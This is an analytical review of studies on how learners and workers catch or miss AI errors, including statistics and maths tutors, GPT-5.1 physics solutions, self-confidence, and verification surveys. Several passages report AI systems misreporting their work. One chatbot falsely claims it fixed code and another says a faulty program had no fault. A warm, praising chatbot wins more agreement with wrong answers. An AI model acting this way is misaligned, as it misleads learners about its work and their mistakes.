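The Radboud study measured ratings. Liao and Sundar's study did too, but it also recorded who pressed the button. Rathi and colleagues measured choices, although people saw only the opening words before choosing. Steyvers and colleagues measured both ratings and choices on the multiple-choice questions, where people first estimated the chance that the model was right and then picked an answer.

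Readers picked the model's answer 82% of the time and did about as well as the model. Those who read GPT-3.5's answers got 51% correct, and those who read PaLM2's got 45%. When readers picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made readers' estimates more accurate but did not improve their choices.

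A reader who can tell from a hedge that an answer is doubtful may still have no reason to choose a different one. Suppose the model picks option A out of four and hedges, and the reader correctly works out that A has only a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average, so a reader who knows nothing else about the subject should still pick A.

A student at home who doubts an answer can look it up, ask a teacher or leave the question open. Knowing which answers are doubtful helps the student decide which ones to check. At an AUC of 0.59, a student who checked the answers that seemed most doubtful would find only slightly more errors than one who checked at random. At 0.69, the same number of checks would find more of the errors. Steyvers and colleagues' participants couldn't benefit this way, because the experiment required them to pick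 one of four options and gave them nothing to check it against.

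## Studies of learners whose tutor makes mistakes

Students outside a laboratory can usually check an answer against a source such as a textbook or a search engine. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how much such sources protect people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot that sometimes taught them something false. Most of the learners struggled to detect the errors.

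### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

The researchers built the chatbot and put it in an online course similar to those on Coursera. They programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic a learner was studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. The researchers asked them to report anything wrong by pressing a button under the chatbot's reply, and offered a small bonus to encourage this.

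Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to Stevens News. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. At the midpoints of these ranges, the errors lowered scores by about 35 percentage points, so learners missed more than half of the problems they would otherwise have solved. The proportional loss was similar in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, even though people in the quiz could not check the model's answers, while Li's learners had a textbook and a search engine.

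Practice scores partly measure reliance on the chatbot, because a learner who has just read a false rule will apply it to the next problem. The scores alone can't show whether the false idea lasts. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could master the subject. One plausible reason is that learners who apply a false rule and keep failing have no obvious reason to blame the chatbot, and may conclude that they are bad at statistics.

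In surveys and interviews, some learners said they compared a reply with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. Others, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better and accepted its answers without checking. Li thinks the chatbot's eloquence and confidence encouraged this, but the 2025 study didn't vary the wording of its replies. A 2026 follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, did vary the wording.

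Tutors may also not teach students better ways to check. Herklotz and colleagues classified GPT-4's feedback on their mock exam and found that advice on how students could assess or monitor their own learning was by far the rarest kind.

### Reporting an error and noticing one

The 15% includes only correct reports, so learners may have noticed more errors. The practice scores suggest that some learners avoided harm without reporting an error. Suppose that each error affected one problem, and that everyone who reported an error solved that problem. With 15 reports and at least 25 right answers per 100 problems, at least 10 right answers came from people who made no report. Some of them may have noticed the error but not bothered to press the button, or suspected an error without being sure enough to report it. Others may have relied on the textbook, ignored the chatbot's reply or guessed.

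People who expect mistakes may see little point in reporting them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, an AI tutor approved a student's description of some code, even though the description said the opposite of what the code did. The student realised this only after the tutor showed some model answers, and then called the mistake "expected", adding that "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess." This is only one student, but it shows that someone can notice an error and consider it too ordinary to complain about.

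However, learners noticing errors without reporting them can't explain most of the missing reports in the statistics study. If most learners had spotted the errors and worked around them, their scores would not have fallen by half. The fall in scores is therefore better evidence of harm than the reporting rate.

A count of correct reports also leaves out false alarms. The less trusting learners reported more errors, but they may also have flagged more correct replies as errors, so the count alone can't show that they were better at telling the two apart.

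### Comparing learners without full random assignment

Li and colleagues describe their study as a *quasi-experiment*, in which people's choices or circumstances partly decide who gets which treatment. Researchers then have to adjust for other differences between the groups. In a randomised experiment, chance assigns the treatment, so those other differences are due only to luck.

Tiffany Li had used this approach before, in a 2023 study of a computer program that graded short written answers in an introductory computing course. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, by Li, Hsu and colleagues, examined what happens when a program marks a wrong answer as right. The researchers could not assign that experience at random without forcing students to write wrong answers, and they could not decide who would notice a grading mistake without interfering with how students normally think.

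Before collecting data, the researchers listed factors, such as a student's grade, confidence in the answer, and position in the series of questions, that could influence more than one of their measurements. They drew a diagram of which factors could cause which and used it to choose the statistical comparisons. In effect, the analysis compares students who are alike on the listed factors but had different experiences with the grader.

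The learners who encountered the chatbot's errors may have been weaker to begin with. Suppose the errors did no harm, and strong learners solve 80% of the problems and weak ones 20%. For the error group to score about 27% and the other group about 63%, only one in eight learners in the error group would have to be strong, compared with almost three in four in the other group. An imbalance that large is hard to believe, and adjusting for prior knowledge would remove much of it. The overall harm is therefore the study's best-supported result.

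The finding that *undetected* errors caused the harm is less secure, because people who detect errors probably understand more statistics anyway. Researchers can adjust for that knowledge only as well as they measure it, and they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure, such as tiredness.

In the "Bayesian" part of the analysis, researchers start with a range of plausible effects, update it with the data, and express the result as probabilities. To use invented figures, they might report a 95% probability that errors lowered scores by 25 to 45 points. These probabilities depend on the diagram and will be misleading if it omits an important common cause.

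### Which learners were more vulnerable

In the statistics study, people with little experience of chatbots and people whose native language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger falls in their practice scores. Reporting and harm are different outcomes, so a group can do worse on only one of them. For instance, someone who finds it hard to describe a problem in English might not report an error they had noticed.

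The finding about prior knowledge fits the theory that beginners have nothing to check an answer against. But in the 2023 grading study, when the program marked a wrong answer as right, students with higher grades were less likely to notice and their later scores fell further, possibly because they had been more confident in the wrong answer.

The two results are compatible because the false idea came from the chatbot in the statistics study and from the student in the grading study. Learners in the statistics study could use their own knowledge to contradict the chatbot. In the grading study, the student wrote the false idea and the program marked it correct. Knowledge that helps people reject someone else's mistake can also make them more confident in their own, and a tutor's approval then leaves them little reason to check it.

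### Tutors that approve a student's mistake

The grading program showed a model answer and a labelled diagram whatever mark it gave, so every student could have caught a wrong mark. Many students whose wrong answers were marked right didn't, because they skimmed or skipped the feedback once they saw the mark. Marking right answers as wrong did less consistent harm. It lowered later scores among students who took part through a survey, but not among those who were interviewed. The researchers suspect that having to explain their thinking aloud protected the interviewees.

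Current assistants can also let students' mistakes pass. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) examined children who solved tasks in Scratch, a visual programming language, while Gemini watched their screens and talked to them. These are natural errors from a classroom, in 1,170 coded tutor responses:

| What Gemini did | Responses |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified a mistake | 151 |
| Hinted vaguely at a mistake | 33 |
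| Missed a mistake | 371 |
| Described a mistake that didn't exist | 48 |
| Responded when there was no mistake to identify | 567 |

The child had made a mistake in 555 of these cases, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two-thirds. When there was no mistake, it incorrectly reported one about 8% of the time. In one case, its feedback to a child was that some blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. Such feedback approves a child's mistake, just as the grading program approved students' wrong answers.

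Audits that count false statements may miss many of a tutor's mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* lists the few errors that the British tutors flagged in LearnLM's drafts. One was a stray word in Chinese characters, which is easy to spot. But a tutor that says "good, keep going" to a child whose program has a bug may have said nothing false. *EduWild* (2026), a study of 900 real conversations with chatbots that teachers had configured, also counts ways of teaching badly with correct information, such as giving a student the full solution to a problem they have just pasted in.

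### Wrong feedback in a maths tutor

Wrong feedback appeared to do much less harm in an experiment presented at the same 2025 conference as the statistics study. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on 12 maths problems in an online tutoring system. One group got accurate feedback written by a language model, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got no feedback. The errors were a language model's hallucinations, but the researchers decided how often each group saw them.

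Each lesson began and ended with the same two questions, to measure how much learners improved. The learners with accurate feedback improved significantly, and so did those whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups improved more than the learners with no feedback. The learners with half-wrong feedback did not improve significantly. Those whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those with no feedback.

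Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent longer thinking about them and learned from the effort. Some results fit this explanation. Learners thought the feedback was less accurate when it contained more errors, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. (The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found wrong feedback more or less useful, so that result is best ignored.) But extra time and confusion don't prove that learners were thinking more deeply, since people also spend longer on a problem when they are lost.

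The poor result for half-wrong feedback is puzzling if errors stimulate thought. It might mean that feedback is most harmful when it is unpredictable. Learners can work out that they should ignore a tutor that is always wrong, as most students with feedback did in Jones and colleagues' third experiment. If the tutor is wrong half the time, they have to judge each message separately, which is harder.

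The result might also be due to chance. Four equal groups would have about 63 learners each. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about half a standard deviation, which is large for a teaching experiment. Significant improvement in one group but not in another therefore doesn't show that the two differed. Nor does the experiment show that wrong feedback teaches as well as right feedback, since it could easily have missed a smaller difference.

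The contrast with the statistics study still needs explaining. Repeating the same questions can't account for the advantage over the group with no feedback, because it would have helped that group too. The order of events may matter more. Learners using the maths tutor got feedback after an attempt, so they had their own answer to compare it with, while learners in the statistics course could ask the chatbot before trying anything. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) notes that students often use AI tutors this way, asking for the answer and skipping the struggle that would have taught them something.

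Learners can also check many maths answers themselves. If feedback says that the solution to 2*x* + 3 = 13 is *x* = 4, a learner can put 4 back into the equation, get 11 and see that something is wrong. They can't check a false definition of a p-value this way. Models have also done worse in statistics. The Hechinger Report wrote that in 2024 two Berkeley researchers, including Zachary Pardos, a co-author of the maths experiment, reduced ChatGPT's teaching errors to nearly zero in algebra but only to 13% in statistics.

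A built-in check, such as the error message that faulty code often produces, helps only if the learner can interpret it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who passed an error message back to a chatbot and got working code. Another student couldn't understand the message, and the chatbot wrongly said it had fixed the problem. A third was trying to repair a deliberately faulty program, but the chatbot failed several times and then said the program had no fault. That student could easily have concluded that the exercise was broken.

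Like the maths experiment, *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) suggests that people can learn from an unreliable assistant. Students discussed their physics misconceptions with GPT-4o, which played a fellow student. They improved more on a standard mechanics test than students who had chatted with it about historical physicists, although GPT-4o itself got up to 40% of the test's questions wrong. The comparison group hadn't discussed mechanics at all, so the result shows that a fallible partner can be better than none. To measure the effect of the errors on learning, the researchers would need a third group whose partner made no mistakes.

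### Engineering students who judged GPT-5.1's solutions

Students in the engineering study mostly caught the hallucinations, but its headline result is about the ones they missed, so it is often easier to misread than the other two studies. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, first looked for questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong. They gave it screenshots of 20 questions on mechanics and 26 on electricity and magnetism, asking each one 100 times. It answered correctly 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism.

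The errors fell into two types. On some questions the model's answers were scattered over two or more options, so a student who asked again might well have got a different answer and become suspicious. On others the model was consistently wrong, so asking again would only have made the answer look more reliable. It never got three of the mechanics questions right, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

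The researchers then showed four of GPT-5.1's solutions to 38 engineering students who had taken, or were taking, a relevant course. Two solutions were right and two were wrong, and both errors were of the consistent type. Each solution named an option and gave a short reason. The students had to say whether each was correct, without using AI.

| Solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
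|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

Students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions and accepted 79% of the right ones. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, well above the roughly 0.6 for readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Underreliance was the more common problem in this sample, although Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinations.

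The students' suspicion was appropriate in a survey where half of the solutions were wrong. If an assistant were wrong on only 5 of 100 questions, and students rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the survey, they would reject four or five of the wrong answers and about 20 of the right ones. Roughly four in five of their rejections would then be mistaken. In practice, they would probably become less suspicious of such an assistant and then miss more of its errors.

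Students who used AI more frequently tended to make fewer correct judgements overall (rank correlation −0.36, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). With 38 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and −0.05. Students who were more confident in their ability to spot hallucinations also tended to make fewer correct judgements, but this correlation (−0.30) narrowly missed statistical significance.

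Deutsch and Oca describe this as an association between heavier AI use and poorer detection of hallucinations, but the score counted all four judgements, including those of correct solutions. Students made 22 mistakes, rejecting correct solutions 16 times and accepting wrong ones only six times. Heavy users may therefore have been worse at recognising correct solutions, or at physics in general. The correlation also does not show that AI use weakens judgement, since students who find physics hard have more reason to use AI.

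The result seems to conflict with the statistics study, in which people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors, but using a chatbot often is different from knowing how chatbots fail. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who used a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer. Higher chatbot literacy had the opposite association, with each additional point on the literacy score associated with about 1.5 times the odds of being right. Experience may therefore help if it teaches people where assistants go wrong, but it may do harm if it only makes people more comfortable with them.

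### Why the detection rates differ so much

The four main studies differ in more than their subjects:

| | Errors | What learners knew | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics chatbot | Planted | Mostly new to the material | Reports, practice scores, self-efficacy |
| Maths tutor | A model's hallucinations, at a rate the researchers set | Varied, measured by a pre-test | Improvement, time, confusion, perceived accuracy |
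| Engineering survey | GPT-5.1's natural errors, which the researchers selected | Had taken or were taking a relevant course | Judgements of four solutions, confidence |
| Computing autograder | The program's natural grading mistakes | Introductory course | Later answers, time spent on feedback, self-assessment |

The engineering students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, while the statistics learners reported about 15% of the errors. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in their tasks rather than from the engineering students being better judges. The engineering students only had to decide whether each solution was right, and they had to answer every time. The statistics learners were trying to solve problems and learn new ideas, and had to interrupt that work to report an error. They also needed the chatbot's information, whereas the engineering students didn't need to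 accept any solution to complete the survey.

Researchers could test whether learners miss errors because they lack knowledge or because they aren't looking for them. They could ask half of the learners in a statistics course to mark each of the tutor's replies as right or wrong, and leave the other half to report errors when they noticed them. If the first half caught most of the errors, the main obstacle would be inattention. If they still missed most of them, the main obstacle would be lack of knowledge, and reminders to be careful wouldn't help much.

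Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are meeting a concept for the first time, and bringing them in later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. The statistics and maths results support her assumption that knowledge matters, since learners with more prior knowledge lost less in one study and recognised wrong feedback better in the other. The grading study is a reason for caution, because better students were the most easily misled when the program approved their own mistakes. Students who revise with a chatbot late in the course will often be asking it whether an answer they have already written is right.

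## How learners with low self-confidence respond

A student whose answer differs from the assistant's has to decide which to believe. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray reported from research on automation that people hand a task to a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. If this also holds for AI assistants, learners who doubt themselves will accept more wrong answers than equally able learners who don't.

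The rule comes from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which Lee (1992) describes in the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they repeatedly rated their trust and self-confidence. In simplified form, an operator uses the automation when

$$T-C+b>0$$

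where *T* is trust in the machine, *C* is self-confidence and *b* is a personal bias towards automatic or manual control. A statistical model built on these three things accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used each controller. The ratings don't deserve all the credit for this, because the biases also mattered, and they matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

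### Two equally able learners

Suppose that Maya and Tom each solve 70% of the problems on a probability worksheet, and both correctly believe that the assistant solves 80%. Maya thinks she gets only 50% right, while Tom thinks he gets 90% right. On one problem, both have the right answer, 1/6, but the assistant gives 1/3. Personal bias aside, Maya changes her answer because she rates the assistant 30 points above herself (80 − 50), and Tom keeps his because he rates the assistant 10 points below himself (80 − 90).

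The picture changes over 100 problems. If the learners' mistakes have nothing to do with the assistant's, and Maya always follows the assistant while Tom never does, they score as follows:

| Who is right at first | Problems | Maya's final answer | Tom's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and assistant | 56 | Right | Right |
| Learner only | 14 | Wrong | Right |
| Assistant only | 24 | Right | Wrong |
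| Neither | 6 | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total right** | | **80** | **70** |

Tom gets 14 of the 20 problems on which the assistant is wrong, and Maya gets none. But Maya does better overall, because the assistant is better at these problems than either of them. A study of only the assistant's wrong answers would therefore make Tom's confidence seem purely beneficial. If the assistant were right only 60% of the time, Maya would score 60 and Tom would still score 70. Someone who could tell which answer was right in each disagreement would score 94, so judging individual answers well helps more than being generally confident or humble.

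Another learner, Ravi, also thinks he gets half of the problems right, and he does, whereas Maya underrates herself. He changes his answers just as she does, so anyone who measured only confidence and acceptance couldn't tell them apart.

Researchers also need to separate confidence in the subject from confidence in spotting an AI's errors. A learner might be sure of their own probability calculations but doubt that they could find a mistake in somebody else's. Confidence in spotting errors may not reflect skill. Among Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, higher confidence in spotting errors was, if anything, associated with worse judgements.

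The rule also leaves out the option of checking. Maya doesn't have to choose between her answer and the assistant's if she can look up the method.

### Self-confidence and checking at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one, which they mostly took to mean making sure that the output was good. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in evaluating what the AI produced. The survey did not ask about their skill.

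People reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds of critical thinking. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of self-confidence and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

To see what this means, take a worker with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, or odds of 1.5. For a worker who is two points less confident in themselves but otherwise the same, the survey's model gives

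$$1.5\times e^{-2\times 0.26}\approx 0.89$$

which is a chance of 47%. For one who has just one more point of confidence in the AI, the odds are 1.5 × *e*<sup>−0.69</sup> ≈ 0.75, or a chance of 43%. By this measure, one point of extra faith in the AI matters more than two points of self-doubt.

The comments suggest that self-doubt might lead people to accept the AI's version by default, as some did when they doubted that they could check grammar or write a legal letter. But 58 people mentioned obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject. One wrote that without this knowledge "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer". Someone in that position would probably report low self-confidence too, even though their difficulty is a lack of knowledge.

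The survey relies on people's memories of their own thinking and doesn't record whether the AI was right. Some respondents may also have rated themselves as confident because they remembered checking the output successfully.

### Confidence when the chatbot is wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, published in May 2026, the researchers controlled when the chatbot was wrong. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. GPT-4.1 had produced a right and a wrong answer to each question, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could also search the web or ask other chatbots.

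The table shows how the odds of a right final answer changed when a person's rating was one standard deviation higher. A value above 1 means people with higher ratings did better. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Higher rating of | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own answer | 1.46 | 1.06* |
| Familiarity with the topic | 0.64 | 1.42 |
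| How hard the question was for the chatbot | 2.48 | 0.21 |
| Trust in chatbots | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Chatbot literacy | 1.51 | 0.86* |

People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot did much better when the chatbot was wrong and much worse when it was right. Like Learner B, they distrusted the chatbot but were not good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Self-confidence looks more useful, since it was associated with better results when the chatbot was wrong and made no clear difference when the chatbot was right.

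However, people rated their confidence *after* choosing an answer. Anyone who found a reliable web page would probably be both right and confident, even if they had started with no idea. These ratings therefore can't show that self-confident people resist errors better.

Familiarity with the topic is a different kind of confidence, and it carried its own risk. People who felt they knew the topic were more likely to go along with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong, so feeling familiar with a topic evidently doesn't mean being able to check claims about it. Perhaps the chatbot's answer sounded right because it mentioned things they had heard of.

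The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and praised the question. When the answer was wrong, people had about 2.1 times the odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. The estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 1.9 times, so warmth probably makes people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong. The researchers emphasise the result for wrong answers because the effect for right answers fell just short of statistical significance. The main analysis didn't test whether warmth has more influence on people who are unsure of themselves.

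Whether people checked seems to have depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit any. If students behave similarly, feeling unsure about a particular question may not be enough to make them look it up.

### Self-efficacy and dependence on AI

Research on students more often measures academic self-efficacy, a broader belief that they can succeed in their studies. Two surveys from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how it relates to dependence on AI.

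Zhang (2026), in *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*, surveyed 428 students at five universities in eastern China. Students with lower self-efficacy reported more dependence on AI (correlation −0.42). Stress and a belief that AI was useful accounted for less than half of this association. Zhang measured self-efficacy three weeks before dependence, but this doesn't establish which came first, since the students could already have been dependent on AI before the first questionnaire.

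Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, surveyed 227 students in Riyadh and found that those who were more dependent on AI had higher self-efficacy. The association was moderate (standardised coefficient 0.25) after controlling for how long they used AI each day. Alqahtani suggests that finishing work with AI can make students feel more capable.

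Differences in the survey questions may partly explain the conflict. One of Zhang's items is about whether students can do well "through my own efforts", while Alqahtani's scale covers managing academic challenges in general. A student who always has an assistant available might reasonably agree that they can manage academic challenges but not that they can do well through their own efforts. The samples also differed, and three-fifths of the Saudi students were in health sciences.

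Neither survey establishes whether self-doubt makes students accept AI errors. Their measures of dependence include feelings such as anxiety when AI is unavailable, which a student can have while still checking every answer. Neither main analysis included grades, so the link with dependence may exist because weaker students have lower self-efficacy and need more help.

Another study, *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?*, found that academic stress was the strongest predictor of dependence. Telling students about AI's errors and risks did not necessarily put them off using it. A student under pressure may keep using an assistant for reasons largely unrelated to how accurate they think it is.

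### When an AI changes people's self-confidence

Working with AI can also change people's self-confidence, which all these surveys treat as something people already have when they start using it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 American adults to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI, a conventional prediction program rather than a chatbot, was right 80% of the time, and the confidence figure it showed for each prediction also averaged 80%.

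While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's. Most of this shift remained in the last stage, when the AI was no longer available. Confidence moved less among the half of participants who learned after each question whether they had been right, and by the last stage their remaining shift could have been due to chance.

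Participants' skill did not improve to match their confidence. Their own predictions were right about 64% of the time, with no significant change between stages. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were already overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their self-assessment less accurate.

Another 44 people were underconfident, and a small shift helped them. Someone who is right 64% of the time but only 55% confident is 9 points too low. Raising their confidence to 65% would almost remove the error, but raising it to 80% would leave them 16 points too high.

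One weakness is that no group answered all 120 questions alone, so we can't tell how much of the change came from practice. Li and colleagues point out that some very confident people became less confident, as we would expect if they were imitating the AI. Some would probably have done so anyway, because unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time. The effect of feedback is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random, but it shows only that feedback limits the shift in confidence, not that the AI caused the shift.

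If assistants have the same effect, a confident one could leave an unsure student feeling more capable than they are. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, access to an assistant raised people's confidence even though half of its answers were wrong. But learners in Tiffany Li's statistics course lost self-efficacy after errors they didn't detect. They went on to fail practice problems, whereas people who get no sign of failure can keep the confidence they gained from the assistant.

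### Novice programmers who struggled

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed how self-doubt and wrong suggestions combine as a student works. They recorded 21 students in an introductory C++ course writing a program to decide whether a list contained more positive or negative numbers. They tracked the students' eye movements and asked them to think aloud. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types.

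Twenty of the 21 students finished within the 35-minute limit, but about half struggled. Copilot suggested that one of them add each number to a running total, which the task didn't require. The suggested line used a variable that didn't exist yet, so the student created it and continued in the wrong direction. Students who had already planned a solution were better at ignoring suggestions like this.

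Prather and colleagues report that the struggling students accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 25% for the others. Averaging their figures for individual students gives 32.5% and 25% instead. The published averages appear to put the one student who didn't finish in the wrong group. With only ten and eleven students in the groups, either difference could easily be due to chance.

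The acceptance rate also doesn't capture much of students' reliance on AI. One struggling student accepted only 17% of Copilot's suggestions, but copied a whole program from ChatGPT and then had to ask the researcher how a loop stops.

Students with higher course grades also had higher self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ability, which the researchers measured a week later (correlation 0.55, though with so few students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8). Students who made more negative remarks about their own ability also had more difficulties. One student tried to solve the problem alone, gave in and read ChatGPT's solution, then said, "I gave up too soon. I am a failure." It is hard to tell whether self-doubt made this student turn to ChatGPT or getting stuck caused both.

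Afterwards, the same student said that ChatGPT had helped to "validate my initial problem solving", although they had changed their code to match its solution. Prather and colleagues saw this in several struggling students and call it an illusion of competence. A learner who is underconfident while working can therefore become overconfident after finishing.

As a test of tools, the study is now mainly of historical interest, because current assistants would rarely get such a simple exercise wrong. A struggling student today would probably see fewer bad suggestions, but might finish the exercise without discovering what they didn't understand.

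Later research supports this account's claims about knowledge better than its claims about confidence. Mahmoud cites a review of 31 studies in which novices struggled to write prompts for AI and evaluate its explanations of code. Another review, of 72 studies, found that success with AI often carried over poorly to independent work. But in a controlled study from 2023, also cited by Mahmoud, programming students' self-efficacy rose when AI was part of a planned course activity, so low self-efficacy isn't an inevitable result of using AI.

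### The cost of overconfidence

If self-doubt leads learners to accept errors, making them more confident could help, but it could also lead them to reject correct answers. Tom, for example, rejected 24 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on AI and self-assessment, including an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. People who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 90 people who could revise their prediction after seeing the AI's. Those whose self-confidence was further from their accuracy, mostly because it was too high, switched less often from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But they also rejected more of the AI's right answers, and their final accuracy was lower.

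Using AI can encourage overconfidence. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the first, access to a language model raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most, but this tendency shrank or disappeared. Strong students may therefore need as much help with self-assessment as weak ones. Overconfidence may also explain why the better students in the 2023 grading study were more easily misled when the program approved their wrong answers.

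The better aim is for learners to know which of their answers are likely to be right. Maya would gain a lot from knowing which 14 of her answers to defend, but nothing from becoming as confident as Tom. Koch cites research by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more sensibly and performed better when using it.

### Does self-doubt cause acceptance?

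Low self-confidence could go with accepting errors even if it had no effect at all. Suppose that people who know the relevant fact accept 20% of wrong answers and people who don't know it accept 80%, however confident they are. If 70% of confident learners know the fact and only 30% of unconfident learners do, the acceptance rates are

$$0.7\times 20\%+0.3\times 80\%=38\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.3\times 20\%+0.7\times 80\%=62\%$$

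The unconfident learners accept 24 percentage points more of the errors, entirely because they know less. None of the surveys of students or workers can rule out this explanation, because their main analyses include no measure of skill. Prather and colleagues' study can't separate self-efficacy from grades either, because the two rose together.

Lee's pasteurisation experiments are better evidence that self-confidence matters, because they followed the same operators over time. Fixed differences in ability can't explain why one person uses automation more at some times than at others. Li and colleagues also cite work by Chong and colleagues, who found that negative feedback lowered people's self-confidence and that people accepted more of an AI's suggestions when their self-confidence was low. But people also learn from feedback how well they are performing, so accepting more advice after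 failing may be sensible.

In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, false answers persuaded unsure students about as much as true ones did. But these students usually knew less about the questions they felt unsure about. Self-doubt probably makes some learners accept errors they could have caught, but current evidence better supports lack of knowledge as the cause.

Researchers could test the effect of self-confidence directly by changing it without changing what learners know. They could teach everyone the same lesson, then give half the learners an easy quiz and the other half a very hard one, on material unrelated to the answers they will judge. Everyone would then see the same mix of right and wrong answers from an assistant and have a chance to check them. If only knowledge matters, the two groups should accept the same answers.

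The results would also show how self-doubt affects learners, if it does. Under Lee and Moray's rule, the less confident group should accept more answers, both right and wrong. But the survey of knowledge workers suggests that people who doubt themselves also check less. In that case, the less confident group would become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and teaching them to trust the assistant less would not be enough to help them.

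## What surveys, interviews and chat records add

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and people answered them in a single sitting. Surveys, interviews and chat records cover everyday use, where errors occur naturally and people choose what to ask, can check an answer wherever they like, and face the consequences if it is wrong. But usually nobody knows which answers were wrong, so these sources are better evidence about how often people check than about how many errors they accept.

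### How often people say they check

Ryser and colleagues quote a finding that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees. They asked employees who used AI at work how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". About 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes" or more often.

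The 66% therefore includes everyone who had done it even once. The question also covered AI tools of every kind, and "evaluating" could mean looking something up or just considering whether the output made sense. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about habits, the answers suggested more care. On average across five questions, such as whether people verified output before using it, about half of employees said they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always.

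The survey included 2,499 students, most of them at university. Of those who used AI in their studies, 76% had relied on its output without evaluating it, 27% rarely and 49% at least sometimes. Students were more likely than employees to use AI regularly (83% compared with 58%), so they had more opportunities to rely on unevaluated output.

In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, using mostly open questions about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used assistants, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. By these answers, 62% left at least some information unchecked, which nearly matches the other survey, although these users seem more careful if only the 11% who never verified are counted.

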